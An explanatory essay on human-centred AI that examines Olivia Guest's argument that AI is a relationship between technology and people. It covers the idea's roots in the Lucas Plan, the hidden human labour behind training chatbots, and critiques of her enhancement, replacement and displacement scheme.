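# Human-centred AI and the view of AI as a relationship between technology and people

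## What human-centred AI means and where the idea came from

Human-centred AI (HCAI) means designing, testing and governing artificial intelligence around human needs, abilities, control and experience. Its supporters work in universities, technology firms and governments, and most of them want AI to add to what people can do rather than replace them. The idea goes back to arguments about factory automation in the 1970s, although the label became common only after about 2019.

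People who discuss AI, inside and outside the programme, mostly assume that intelligence is a property of the machine, and that testers can measure it without knowing who will use the machine. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rejects this property view. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025), she argues for a relational account of AI, as a relationship between technology and people in which the technology appears to do some human mental work.

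### A chatbot and a worried parent

A chatbot that passes medical students' exams may still fail to help a parent decide whether to take a feverish child to hospital, and its exam score would not reflect that failure. The parent may leave out a symptom without knowing that it matters. The chatbot may list four possible illnesses, including the right one, and the parent may settle on another. The parent may also not believe sound advice.

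On the property view, "good at medicine" describes the chatbot alone. The parent failed to draw on its ability, but the chatbot is still good at medicine, just as a doctor is still good when a patient ignores the advice. On a relational account, the phrase describes the chatbot and the parent together. Someone who holds this account can reply that the exam result also depended on people, because an examiner chose the relevant facts, wrote them out in medical language and left out the rest. At home, nobody does that work. Experiments can test how well exam scores predict what happens with real users, and researchers have run a trial of medical advice to do this.

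An AI model is a computer program that gets much of its behaviour from data. Developers choose a mathematical structure with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure called training changes those numbers until the program's outputs fit examples in the data. A large language model is an AI model for text. Training adjusts it to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous collection of writing, and it produces an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. A chatbot like the parent's is a large language model with further training in conversation and a window to type in. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions with an answer key. Most benchmarks are model-only tests, in which no user takes part.

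Cognitive labour is mental work such as calculating, remembering, writing, judging or recognising. Guest uses a pocket calculator to illustrate how people hand it over to machines. Someone adding two numbers on it hands over only the addition, and still has to know which numbers to enter, which operation to choose and how to work the device. The parent still has to do a good deal more, from noticing the symptoms to deciding which to mention and weighing the reply.

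"Human in the loop" here means any person whose work or decision is part of how the system operates. Engineers often use the phrase more narrowly, for a supervisor who approves what a machine proposes. The wider sense includes the parent, a nurse who checks the chatbot's advice if the company employs one, and the workers who graded practice answers during the model's training. The chatbot, all these people, the company, the local hospital and the rules on medical advice together form a sociotechnical system.

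### Four definitions and four themes

Yvonne Rogers, a professor of interaction design at University College London, wrote in a 2022 passage that Guest quotes that AI should "enhance human capacities" and give people better experiences, rather than automate them away. She also wanted designers to reckon with "the creeping creepiness of AI". The same year, Werner Geyer and colleagues at IBM described systems that amplify and augment human abilities rather than displace them. They also called for human control, transparent operation, equitable outcomes and respect for privacy. On its current team page, *Human-Centered AI*, IBM Research still aims to extend human capabilities "for the good of our products, clients, and society at large".

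Governments approached human-centred AI through law. Madiega (2019), in *EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a "human-centric" approach that respects European values and principles. In the passage Guest takes from the briefing, this approach makes human values central to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI, and bases this on human dignity and fundamental rights. This concern differs from that of Rogers and IBM, since a hospital could respect all its radiologists' rights and still leave them worse at reading scans.

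The fourth definition comes from psychology. In *Advanced Studies in Human-Centred AI*, a call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Behavioral Sciences*, Wills puts "human behaviour and experience" at the centre of AI research. While Rogers, Geyer and Madiega were concerned with how AI ought to treat people, Wills is mostly concerned with what researchers ought to study: whether artificial neural networks (the kind of model behind today's chatbots) can safely support radiologists or therapists, whether they repeat human biases, and whether methods from experiments on people and animals can explain what the networks do.

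Guest reads these definitions alongside university courses and research centres and finds four themes in them:

- supporting or enhancing human skills, without displacing the skills or violating rights;
- building values such as transparency and explainability into systems;
- taking human behaviour as the benchmark, so that success means human-like or human-level performance;
- studying the systems with psychological methods, as if they stood on the same footing as people.

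The list is fair, but its themes are not equally well supported. Support for skills and built-in values both appear across the definitions from Rogers, IBM and the Parliament's briefing. Of the four definitions quoted, only the call for papers includes human performance as a benchmark and psychological methods. Wills is also more sceptical than the quotation in Guest's paper suggests. She gives the claim that neural networks "now perform at human levels" as his example of human-centred AI, but in the original he says that people sometimes claim this and asks how far the evidence supports them.

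There is also some strain between the themes. A hospital manager with a budget could see a network that matches radiologists on scans as a candidate for their job, so a programme that measures progress by human-level performance may produce the systems that its other half warns against. Guest herself objects to the psychological methods. She argues that researchers who run experiments designed for people and animals on a neural network are assuming that it has a comparable psychological standing, which is the point in question. A psychologist could answer that an experiment can map a system's errors without any assumption about minds. That seems right for modest uses of the method, but much less so once researchers write about what the network believes or wants.

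### From the Lucas Plan to the Stanford institute

The aim of augmenting people is about as old as interactive computing. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a "symbiosis" of people and computers, and in 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for augmenting human intellect. But the phrase "human-centred systems" owes much to British trade unionists.

In 1976 workers at Lucas Aerospace published a plan for what they and the company could make. They listed 150 products, including kidney dialysis machines and heat pumps, according to *Mike Cooley*, a profile of the aerospace design engineer and union activist by Right Livelihood, the foundation that gave him its award in 1981. Management eventually rejected the plan. In *Architect or Bee?*, Gill (2016) calls Cooley the plan's architect and the plan the foundation of the British human-centred movement. Gill also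 credits the plan with spurring the movements for democratic participation in Scandinavia and for humanising work in Germany. He was writing a tribute to a colleague of thirty years, so the credit may be generous.

Cooley's 1980 book, which The Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary* (2020) describes as a critique of the automation and computerisation of engineering work, was also called *Architect or Bee?* The title comes from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by imagining the structure before building it. Cooley feared that computers would turn architects into bees. *Human Centred Systems* (Cooley, 1987) gives the example of HARNESS, a software package that let architects use only a stock of ready-made building elements, which they arranged around a route. Architects told a British Computer Society meeting that colleagues who had used such systems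 for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work because employers thought they had lost their skills. This is hearsay from one profession, and Cooley called for research into whether the technology or the way firms used it was at fault.

The worry stemmed from Taylorism, the "scientific management" of the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, who wanted managers to do the thinking and workers to follow exact instructions. Cooley saw the same split moving from the workshop into the design office. He therefore distrusted the idea, which still sounds attractive, of giving the machine the routine part of a job and the person the creative part. He argued that design can't be divided this way, because designers move back and forth between calculation and judgement, and nobody can say in advance when judgement will be needed.

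Lathe automation illustrates Cooley's alternative. In the usual method, a programmer describes each cut in symbolic commands for points, lines and surfaces, and the machine follows the resulting tape. Because the program contains the turner's knowledge, the turner has little left to do. Cooley described another method, "analogic part programming", in which a skilled machinist watches a display of the tool and the workpiece and guides the cut with a crank or joystick. The computer derives the tool's path from those movements. Both methods automate the lathe, but the second needs a machinist who knows how to cut metal. Large companies showed little enthusiasm for it, which Cooley attributed to politics, though cost is another possible explanation.

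Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in the same circle, saw a similar choice in design software. Developers could accept the designer's skill and build better tools for it, or they could break the work into a sequence of simple choices for someone with less training. He chose the first approach and built software for designing control systems. It drew graphs of a design's stability, speed of response and sensitivity to disturbances, and left the engineer to judge them and decide what to change.

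European funding followed for a project to build what Cooley called the world's first human-centred computer-integrated manufacturing system. He reported that it had nine partners in three countries, with Danish teams working on design, German partners on planning and British ones on manufacture. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the partners in what appears to be the same project built a prototype for small and medium batches and installed it at users' sites. The publisher Springer had already launched *AI & Society* in July 1986, with "journal of human-centred systems" as its subtitle and Cooley as chairman of its board.

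Human-centred AI also grew out of work on usability. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, compares today's AI with the personal computers of the 1980s, which their makers designed mainly for experts until a movement for human-centred design turned attention to ordinary users. The person at the centre is not quite the same in the two traditions, because the Lucas workers wanted a say in what the firm made and how they made it, which users of well-designed software don't get.

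The term became popular in 2019. Stanford University launched its Institute for Human-Centered AI that year, with a mission that included applications to "augment human capabilities" (Rogers, Churchill and colleagues, *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, 2026). The EU published its AI ethics guidelines in April, and the European Commission described AI as a tool to serve people and increase their well-being, not an end in itself. Legislation came later. More than two dozen universities have since set up centres or laboratories for the approach. The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wrote its best-known design framework, described the goal in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, as being to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency".

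As the label spread, it grew broader and vaguer. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-Centered AI?* includes human needs, values, well-being, empathy, ethics and user experience in its definition, and probably few developers would say they oppose any of these. Cooley's version was narrower and easier to fail because it depended on whether the machinist still needed to know how to cut metal.

Rogers and colleagues write that "everything changed" when generative AI, which produces text and images on request, arrived in late 2022. The field's own work changed too. Generative AI can now simulate users, analyse interviews and invent the fictional "personas" that designers plan around, and at least one company sells user research without any real users. More than 400 researchers signed an open letter against using it for one kind of interview analysis, arguing that finding meaning in what people say is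 a human practice. Others replied that the software could assist researchers without replacing them. The field had urged everyone else to use AI to augment people rather than replace them, and it now has to decide whether to do the same in its own work.

### A design aim and a claim about what AI is

"Centre the human" is a design aim about what developers, employers and legislators should do. "AI is a relation between technology and people" is a claim about what AI is, and no recommendation follows from it alone. The two ideas often appear together, but a person can hold either without the other.

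Xu shares the aim of human-centred AI but not the view of AI as a relationship between technology and people. He wants AI to empower people and insists that they keep ultimate authority over it. Yet he credits AI systems with human-like cognitive abilities, "present to varying degrees", and so places some of the intelligence in the machine. He treats a person and an AI system as two cognitive agents working on a joint task, and thinks the results depend on how well the two combine.

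The reverse combination is less common in print. A factory owner, for example, might agree that an automated line's cleverness lies in its relation to the people who programmed it, feed it and repair it, and conclude only that the factory could spend less on some of them.

Guest treats "human-centred" as both a description of AI and an aim for it. She says that AI cannot be anything other than human-centred because, on her account, it always involves human cognition. In this descriptive sense a sweatshop is human-centred too, and it is one of her examples of a harmful relationship. Anyone who accepts the description therefore still needs a way to tell good relationships from bad ones, and Guest offers a classification for this purpose.

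Two designers could look at the parent's conversation with the chatbot and agree on the repair: have the chatbot ask about the symptom the parent left out. The designer with the property view would say the model had the medical skill all along and the parent can now benefit from it, while the designer with the relational view would say the skill did not exist until the parent could use it. They would disagree more seriously about what evidence should count before the chatbot goes on sale. For the relational designer, an exam score cannot show, even in principle, that the chatbot is ready. The property-view designer could also require a trial with real parents as an ordinary precaution, and much of the practical difference between them would then disappear.

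## The argument that AI is a relationship between technology and people

Guest defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact (a made thing, from an abacus to a chatbot) appears to do some human cognitive labour. Every such relationship includes people, and she argues that people are often hidden behind the artefact too. She therefore thinks all AI is human-centred, and she distrusts tests of the artefact by itself.

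Her paper first appeared as a preprint in 2025. *Behavioral Sciences*, a peer-reviewed journal, published it in April 2026 in a special issue for which Wills had written the call for papers. The argument was the same in both versions.

### The calculator test

Suppose someone adds 47 and 85 on a calculator, which returns 132. To decide whether this is AI, Guest imagines removing the calculator. The person would then have to do the sum in their head or on paper, which is cognitive labour, so this counts as AI. It doesn't matter how the calculator works or whether it understands numbers. Taking over any part of the work, "however small", is enough.

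On this definition, "AI" refers to a relationship between technology and people, not to a device. A calculator in a drawer is therefore not AI. The same calculator can be harmless when an accountant uses it and harmful when the user is a child who has not yet learned to add.

A saw fails the test because it mostly replaces physical labour, and the carpenter does the measuring and judging with or without it. Guest also uses the saw as her example of a relationship without AI, but her reason is that the person sawing does a good deal of visible work, while a chatbot's user contributes only the prompt. That difference can't set the boundary, because an abacus user does nearly all the work too, and Guest counts the abacus as AI even though she calls it "merely decorative" for anyone who has forgotten how to move the beads.

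Her description of chatbot users is also too sweeping, because some supply much more than a prompt. In Replication Index's *Against the "Against"* (2025), a blog reply to a related paper by Guest and colleagues about AI in universities, a researcher who is not a native English speaker describes using AI to polish prose so that reviewers will judge the ideas.

The calculator test gives a clearer boundary, though an odd one. Carpenters often rest the saw in a mitre box, a slotted guide that holds the blade at a set angle, so that they don't have to judge the angle themselves. Under this test, a carpenter using a saw is in an AI relationship only when also using a mitre box.

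A thermostat easily counts as AI under this view. Before thermostats, someone had to notice that the room was cold and decide to turn up the heating, and now they set a temperature once. Guest mentions it as a device that doesn't take away any of people's skills, since they can still feel whether they are cold.

The alarm clock also passes the test, and it took over an actual job. In 1931 Mary Smith, a knocker-upper, woke the dockers of Limehouse, in London, with a peashooter. She kept track of the time so that her customers didn't have to. An alarm clock appears to do her job, but it does only some of it. It keeps track of the time once its owner has set it, but Guest points out that it can't guarantee that they wake up, because people sleep through alarms, and parents still wake their children for school.

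### What "appears" leaves open

Because she uses the word "appears", Guest can call something AI without first deciding whether the machine thinks. She explains that when she compares a camera to a person, she is comparing their roles, "whether factual or perceived", and not claiming that their mechanisms are alike. A camera records a scene and so does a person looking at it, which is enough for her purposes. The relationship is still AI even if somebody is secretly doing the work inside the machine, because the machine still appears to do it.

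However, appearances vary with the observer. A householder may think a thermostat decides that the room is cold, while an engineer sees only a switch. Guest writes that an alarm clock may seem non-cognitive "to the untrained eye". This suggests that the analyst's view counts for more than the user's, but she gives no rule for settling disagreements.

A supporter of the property view could accept Guest's whole definition and add that some machines appear to do cognitive labour because they do it. The definition doesn't rule this out, and Guest herself writes that the calculator "really does take over arithmetic". She therefore needs other arguments against the property view. She argues that hidden people do much of the work, and that no match between a machine's output and a person's could show that the machine thinks.

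### Coats, prices and hidden people

Guest argues that all AI involves human cognition, "as a user, as a human-in-the-loop ...". There has to be a user who wants the sum or the early start. Human cognition is the inspiration because a task counts as cognitive labour only if people can do it, or once did. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, reached a similar view by drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault. The abstract, published in Foucault News (2025), lists the idea that humans are not already at the centre of AI as one of the field's doubtful assumptions.

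AI has human users and is inspired by what people do, but this makes it human-centred only in a weak sense. A saw also has a user, and a mechanical digger does what people once did with spades. By this standard, nearly every tool would be human-centred and AI would not be special. Guest's stronger claim is that AI "*is* humans" in a disguised form, and that claim depends on the hidden workers.

Guest uses an idea from Karl Marx to explain why people overlook these workers. A fetish, in the religious sense, is an object that people make and then treat as if it had powers of its own. Marx thought people treated goods for sale similarly. A coat's price comes out of dealings among people, such as the terms on which someone was employed to sew it, but it looks like a fact about the coat, like its weight. In Marx's words, a relation between people takes on "the fantastic form of a relation between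 things". Guest thinks the same happens with AI. A chatbot's fluency looks like a fact about the chatbot, so people overlook the writers, programmers and low-paid workers behind it. *Creating certainty where there is none*, a study of how people talk about AI, likewise concludes that they ascribe agency to the technology and obscure the role of humans in developing it.

The coat also shows the limit of the idea. Its price depends on relations among people, but its warmth doesn't, and it is just as warm even if the factory underpaid the person who sewed it. On the property view, a chatbot's ability is like that warmth, in that people put it there and the chatbot now has it, so pointing to forgotten workers doesn't refute the view. The ability would be more like the price only if the workers were still doing the thinking.

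### From the Mechanical Turk to the rating screen

Guest's historical example is the Mechanical Turk, an apparent automaton that toured and played chess from the late eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. A person hidden in the cabinet under the puppet controlled its moves and supplied all the chess ability, though the opponent seemed to be losing to clockwork. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, adds the example of the automat, a type of twentieth-century American restaurant where diners bought meals from a wall of coin-operated machines while cooks and dishwashers worked behind it.

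Some recent systems worked in much the same way. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the US union Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity, mentions press coverage of the hundreds of workers in India who remotely kept the checkouts running at Amazon Go, a chain of supposedly automated shops. For *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent months as the human behind "AI" sex chatbots. Using personas assigned by an algorithm, he exchanged messages with lonely people he took to be Americans, who thought they were talking to a machine.

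With an ordinary chatbot, by contrast, a program composes the reply to the parent's question about a fever, and normally no worker sees it first. Most of the hidden work came earlier, in training. Sarkar describes the change in terms of who deserves credit. With most tools, the makers and the users do the creative work, as when a blacksmith forges a chisel and a sculptor carves with it. AI adds the data labeller, who supplies examples of how to do the job. For a system that spots faulty goods on an assembly line, labellers mark the faulty products in a set of pictures, and the program derives a rule from their marks.

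With a language model, the first and largest part of training uses text that people wrote for other purposes. Paid workers then contribute in two main ways. Some write demonstrations, each consisting of a question that a user might ask and the reply a good assistant would give, and developers train the model to predict those replies. Others compare. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use a large number of these choices to train a separate program, called a reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the standard method, the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a rater would prefer answer A to answer B:

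P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The chatbot's tone and refusals still reflect the raters' preferences when a parent uses it, after the raters have moved on to other work.

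Much of this work is insecure and badly paid. Koebler reports that Kenyan data labellers often earn a few dollars a day. Asia's other job was to annotate pornography frame by frame for eight hours at a stretch, and he developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements. Sarkar cites an earlier *Time* investigation, which found that Kenyans earning under $2 an hour had trained the filters that kept toxic language out of ChatGPT.

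Conditions in the United States are better, but less so than one might expect. The union surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. A quarter relied on public assistance. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the sample is small and the union wants to organise these workers.

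Highly educated people now do this work too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the workers. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of autopsy reports, which a model learns to write only after workers have sorted and annotated the material.

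*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes one of the educated recruits under the pseudonym Katya. She had gone into content marketing and found that AI was already doing much of it. An advertisement offering at least $45 an hour led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data. She joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for a good answer. Nobody told her whose model the work was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it had been cancelled.

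The hiding is at least partly deliberate. In *Exploited Data Workers Are "the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself"*, Shaikh (2026) presents a sociologist who accuses AI companies of making workers in the Global South invisible on purpose. Sarkar suggests that companies do this because customers are more impressed by a product that seems magical, and investors prefer a business that seems able to grow without hiring. Some of the workers have begun to publish their own accounts. Nineteen of them, in countries including Venezuela, Kenya and Germany, have researched their own workplaces with their colleagues through the Data Workers' Inquiry.

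Guest is right that AI companies depend on much human work that users don't see. The poor pay is unjust, but it has little bearing on what AI is. If Mercor tripled its rates and published every worker's name, the chatbots would answer just as they do now.

### Training without raters

Some training needs no human rater. Software is the clearest case, as 凤凰网 explains. A computer can check whether code runs and prints what it should, so a model can try repeatedly, and training strengthens whatever worked. Developers can do the same with mathematics problems whose answers they can check. They also train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models have produced. A purer example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess in 2017 from the rules and from games against itself, with no human games to copy, so it is hard to say who the hidden person behind it would be.

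Guest could reply that people are still involved. Programmers wrote AlphaZero, other people invented chess, and people still have to choose the problems and write the automatic checks for code. The models that generate synthetic text also learned from human text. No program can test the quality of an advertisement or a financial analysis the way it can test whether code runs, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Automatic checks have therefore not ended the demand for human judgement, though a written set of criteria can apply to many answers, whereas a rater's choice covers only two.

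This reply makes people part of the history of every AI system, but it doesn't show that a hidden person is doing the system's work now. Guest writes that sweatshop workers may be refining a chatbot's output "in real-time or the recent past", but those are very different situations. If Asia is typing the messages, the machine isn't doing the work, but it may well be doing it now if he rated some messages last year.

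Sarkar borrows a description from another researcher, Blackwell, that suits Guest's argument better. In this description, an AI system replays human judgements much as a record replays a performance. This seems a fair account of a chatbot's manners, which come from its raters, but it is less convincing for a model that has found, by trial and error, working code that nobody had written before. Oddly, Sarkar concludes from the hidden labour that people should think of AI as a tool, while Guest uses the example of a saw to argue that AI is unlike a tool.

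### Matching answers and matching minds

Guest's case against benchmarks applies however the machine was trained. Researchers often take human performance as a target and treat a close match as evidence that, for example, the machine is safe or reasons as people do. She calls this correlationism and thinks it fails wherever computation is involved. Her examples come from arithmetic. A pocket calculator, a large computer and a person with an abacus will all give 132 for 47 + 85, and nobody could tell from the answer whether it came from a circuit or from sliding beads. Likewise, when a chatbot scores as well as medical students, the score doesn't show how it reached its answers.

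She also thinks the reasoning is circular, as in psychological experiments on neural networks, because the tester has already assumed that the machine could understand. A reflection matches a face in many ways, but nobody concludes that there is a second face in the mirror. In her view, adding more tests doesn't help, because no number of correlations amounts to a causal explanation.

Sedlakova (2026) also finds methodological problems with judging AI by human-centred benchmarks, and warns that phrases such as "listening without judgement" often refer to simulated patterns of conversation. By contrast, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, draw on cognitive science to challenge the common assumption of a sharp line between human and artificial cognition.

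Guest is right that a matching answer doesn't prove a matching process, but it can still be evidence of one. If a program makes the same mistakes as people, and keeps making them on new kinds of question, the two are more likely to work in similar ways. The program may also have picked up the mistakes from human writing, which a careful researcher would try to rule out. People judge one another's minds from behaviour too, but they also know that other people have brains like their own, and they don't have that extra evidence for a machine.

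Guest's recommendation goes much further than her argument. She wants human-centred AI to "roundly reject benchmarks as meaningful", but a benchmark that is worthless as evidence of a mind can still show how often a program gets its sums right. Guest relies on this sort of evidence when she credits calculators with "verifiably correct arithmetic". A hospital choosing between two chatbots would like to know which gives fewer wrong answers, even if it thinks neither has a mind, though the scores may not hold up with real patients. Guest also maintains that some parts of cognition, including science, cannot be automated, a claim that AI's work in mathematics now tests.

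### If everything from the abacus up is AI

No printed reply to the paper seems to have appeared. RealKM's *AI is already human-centred, and maybe that's the problem* restates the argument without challenging it, and the podcast episode *Centering Humans with Technology* (Science In Between, 2026) discusses the paper. Nobody appears to have made the obvious objection in print, which is that the definition covers too much. Guest includes the abacus, the sextant and the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that modelled the movements of the heavens. By the calculator test, a shopping list is also AI, because without it the shopper would have to remember what to buy.

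She defines AI this broadly because narrower definitions tend to follow whatever the industry is selling. Chess programs were once a standard example of AI, but many people stopped calling them that when newer systems came along. A definition that includes the abacus won't need rewriting every few years, and it lets researchers compare chatbots with older technologies whose effects on people they already know.

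Guest quotes a sensible standard, that definitions are "agreed conventions" to be judged by their coherence and their fit with common sense, common practice and history. Her definition fits history well but common practice badly, since a legislator drafting rules for AI, or a hospital buying some, needs a word that excludes shopping lists. Guest needs a narrower word too. She writes that AI relationships "hide labour", but she scores the abacus "none" for hidden labour in the preprint's table. Her claim is true of chatbots but false of much of what she calls AI, and she often has to write "contemporary AI" to make clear which she means.

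Even so, the term covers only technology that takes on mental work, not saws, ladders or blankets. Cognitive scientists already call roughly this class "cognitive artefacts", and using that name would have avoided some confusion. It would also have made the paper less provocative, because few people would be surprised that cognitive artefacts involve human cognition.

That points to the other objection, that the conclusion is trivial. If all AI is human-centred, a company that describes its product as human-centred AI has promised nothing. The label already had a similar problem. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a paper on workplace design, argues that writers use "human-centric" as a statement of values with no measurable content, and calls the concept "operationally vacuous".

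Guest answers that judgments such as "harmful" belong to the second step of the analysis. The first step only establishes that a relationship is AI, and the second classifies it as enhancement, replacement or displacement. She also turns the aims of human-centred AI into demands, which a company could fail to meet. The field must act when AI displaces people's skills, and it must stop treating values such as transparency as features that come with a system, because they last only as long as people actively uphold them.

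This keeps the label meaningful, but it makes the redefinition less necessary. Cooley did not have to redefine AI to ask whether the machinist still needed to know how to cut metal. The first step does make it harder to forget that one device can be good for one person and bad for another. A calculator saves an adult time but may keep a child from ever learning to add, and a description of the calculator alone would not show this difference. Someone who holds the property view can also accept that point by judging each use separately. Both sides would then need a reliable way to tell a helpful use from a harmful one.

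## Three kinds of relationship: enhancement, replacement and displacement

Guest sorts AI relationships into three kinds, which can overlap, according to what happens to people. In enhancement, the technology adds to a person's abilities, which she considers beneficial. In replacement, it takes over a task but leaves human ability intact, which she considers neutral. In displacement, it takes over a task and people lose skill or standing, which she considers harmful.

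To classify a relationship, an analyst chooses an artefact, a particular use of it and the human work to compare it with, and then fills in seven rows. Guest lists the entries she considers typical of each kind:

| Row | Enhancement | Replacement | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | beneficial | neutral | harmful |
| Effect on cognition | reskilling | unaffected | deskilling |
| Hidden labour | possible | minimal | maximal |
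| Equivalence to a human | different | worse or same | no |
| Human in the loop | possible | rare | common |
| Human input | transparent | transparent | opaque |
| Desired output | formal | specified | unspecified |

"Equivalence to a human" compares how well the artefact and a person do the same work. "Human in the loop" should cover people who supervise or contribute after the user has entered a request, but she applies this inconsistently. She lists the user for the abacus and the camera, yet writes "none" for the calculator, which also has a user. Human input is transparent when anyone can see what the user did to get the result, such as pressing the keys for 47 + 85. The output is "formal" or "specified" when someone can say exactly what would count as right. She doesn't explain how those two entries differ, and a sum seems to be both.

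### One sum on three machines

Guest assigns the abacus, the pocket calculator and the digital computer to three different kinds of relationship, although all three have the same desired output.

She classes the abacus as enhancement. The user does all the arithmetic by moving the beads, so she lists the human input as "full-blown cognition". She also cites research in which abacus training improved mental arithmetic. She classes the calculator as replacement. Its user needs only enough training to read the symbols and press the buttons, though an adult who uses one can still add without it.

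Guest classes the digital computer as displacement because she compares it with "human computers", people who calculated for a living and who in the twentieth century were often women. Katherine Johnson, who did this work at NASA, worked backwards from where a space capsule should land to the moment of take-off. When NASA adopted electronic machines, her colleagues asked her to check the trajectory the machines had calculated. Guest thinks the machines made it easier to leave such women out of later histories. She also says the machines matched the quantity of the women's work but not its quality, since a woman calculating the path of a shell could ask whether anyone should fire it.

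Guest calls the calculator mostly displacement for a child who has not yet learned to add. When a sum is too big for the machine, such as 60,000,000 + 70,000,000 on an eight-digit display, an adult can add 60 and 70 and put the millions back, but the child can't.

### Clocks, cameras and clothes

Her next cases are less about calculation. She compares the alarm clock with the knocker-upper, rates the clock about as good at the job or somewhat worse, and calls the relationship replacement.

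She compares the camera with human vision and calls the relationship enhancement. The photographer still has to frame the picture, and taking photographs doesn't make anyone's vision worse. People also use photographs to remember things they would otherwise have forgotten.

The garment factory is an example of displacement when compared with a tailor. Guest lists "workers, wages" among its inputs, along with the pattern and the materials. Tailors used to make a few well-fitting clothes that could last a lifetime. Factories make far more, often in harmful conditions and sometimes with underage workers, and bespoke clothes are still better. Wearers have lost something too, because they now buy new trousers when they could once have taken in the old pair.

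### Essays, pictures and companionship

Guest then compares three uses of contemporary AI with human activity: a language model with essay writing, an image generator with an artist, and a chatbot with human companionship. She gives all three the same entries, including "deskilling", "maximal" hidden labour and "worse" than a human, except for the desired output. For the first two, this is an essay or an image that matches the prompt, and for companionship it is "unclear, wellness".

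She says that the user contributes only a prompt and that writing prompts isn't a skill, so the user gains nothing to make up for the practice they missed. They also give up their own voice, because the words or pictures aren't theirs.

For companionship, she adapts an old defence of violent video games, which holds that players know the characters aren't real, so the violence does not carry over into life. She argues that if lonely people also know the chatbot isn't real, they will gain little or nothing from its company, and if they take it for a person, that is worse. But readers who know that a character in a novel is invented may still find comfort in the book. Trials can measure whether lonely people feel better, and the results may differ between people who talk to a chatbot between visits from friends and people who have stopped seeing their friends.

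Guest herself says that an analyst must evaluate "a given use of the artefact". She did this for the calculator, but in these three cases she does not vary the user or the use. "Deskilling" is a reasonable entry for a student who should be learning to write essays, but much less convincing for someone like the researcher who used AI only to polish English prose.

There is some evidence that AI's effect on writing depends on how people use it. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech et al., 2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI, describes an experiment by Chen and Chan that compared two ways of writing with a language model. When the model was a "ghostwriter" and produced most of the text, experts did worse, apparently because its draft anchored them. When it was a "sounding board" and commented on what people had written, non-experts came closer to expert quality. The experiment measured the quality of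 the writing, not the writers' skill afterwards, so it doesn't refute the "deskilling" entry, but it casts doubt on having a single entry for all writing with AI.

The choice of comparison also affects how a technology is classified. Guest compares the camera with eyesight and the image generator with an artist. If she had compared the camera with a portrait painter, it would have looked much more like the image generator, because it took over work that painters did and few of its users learned to paint.

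### The rows do not fix the label

Guest classifies an adult's use of a calculator inconsistently. In the text she calls it "likely enhancement", because adults keep their skills and get answers faster. In her table she labels it replacement, and later she describes it as neutral overall because it offers no new skills. The classification depends on whether speed counts as an added ability, but if it does, nearly every useful machine enhances its users.

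The entry "unaffected" is not quite right for this adult either. She concedes in a footnote that skills such as long division may fade, "but we tolerate this". "Unaffected" therefore seems to mean that nobody much minds the loss, which is a judgement about the importance of long division rather than an observation of how anyone's mind has changed.

The entries for the alarm clock and the camera seem to be swapped. The alarm clock is a case of replacement, which should typically leave cognition "unaffected", but she enters "reskilling" and doesn't name the new skill. She enters "unaffected" for the camera, although enhancement should typically bring "reskilling". The camera's entry at least has an explanation, since a camera can help memory without affecting eyesight, but the row would then need to name the ability it describes.

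Guest offered typical entries rather than a formula. The rows are a useful checklist because they prompt an analyst to ask about hidden workers and lost skills that a product description would omit. However, she doesn't say which rows count for more when they conflict, so two analysts could agree on every entry and still choose different labels.

A more serious gap is that the rows do not specify whose abilities matter. Alarm clocks ended Mary Smith's trade much as electronic computers ended the human computers' trade, yet Guest calls the clock replacement and the computer displacement. She judges the clock by its effect on sleepers, whom it does not harm, but judges the computer by its effect on the workers it harmed. An engineer who gets a trajectory in a second might call the same computer an enhancement. The obvious fix is to fill in the rows separately for each group. Most technologies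 would then get several labels, which her scheme allows.

### What remains when the device is gone

In Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, proposes a simpler scheme that classifies devices by what people can do after losing them. He calls the abacus a complementary artefact because expert users can still calculate with an imagined one. Calculators and satellite navigation are competitive artefacts, because people who lose them are no better off than before they started using them.

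This is much easier to test than seven rows. The 2026 paper *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* takes a similar approach to AI, proposing metrics that separate a real gain in ability from a good joint result that hides growing dependence. But Krakauer puts the calculator in the same class for everyone, which misses the difference between the child and the adult.

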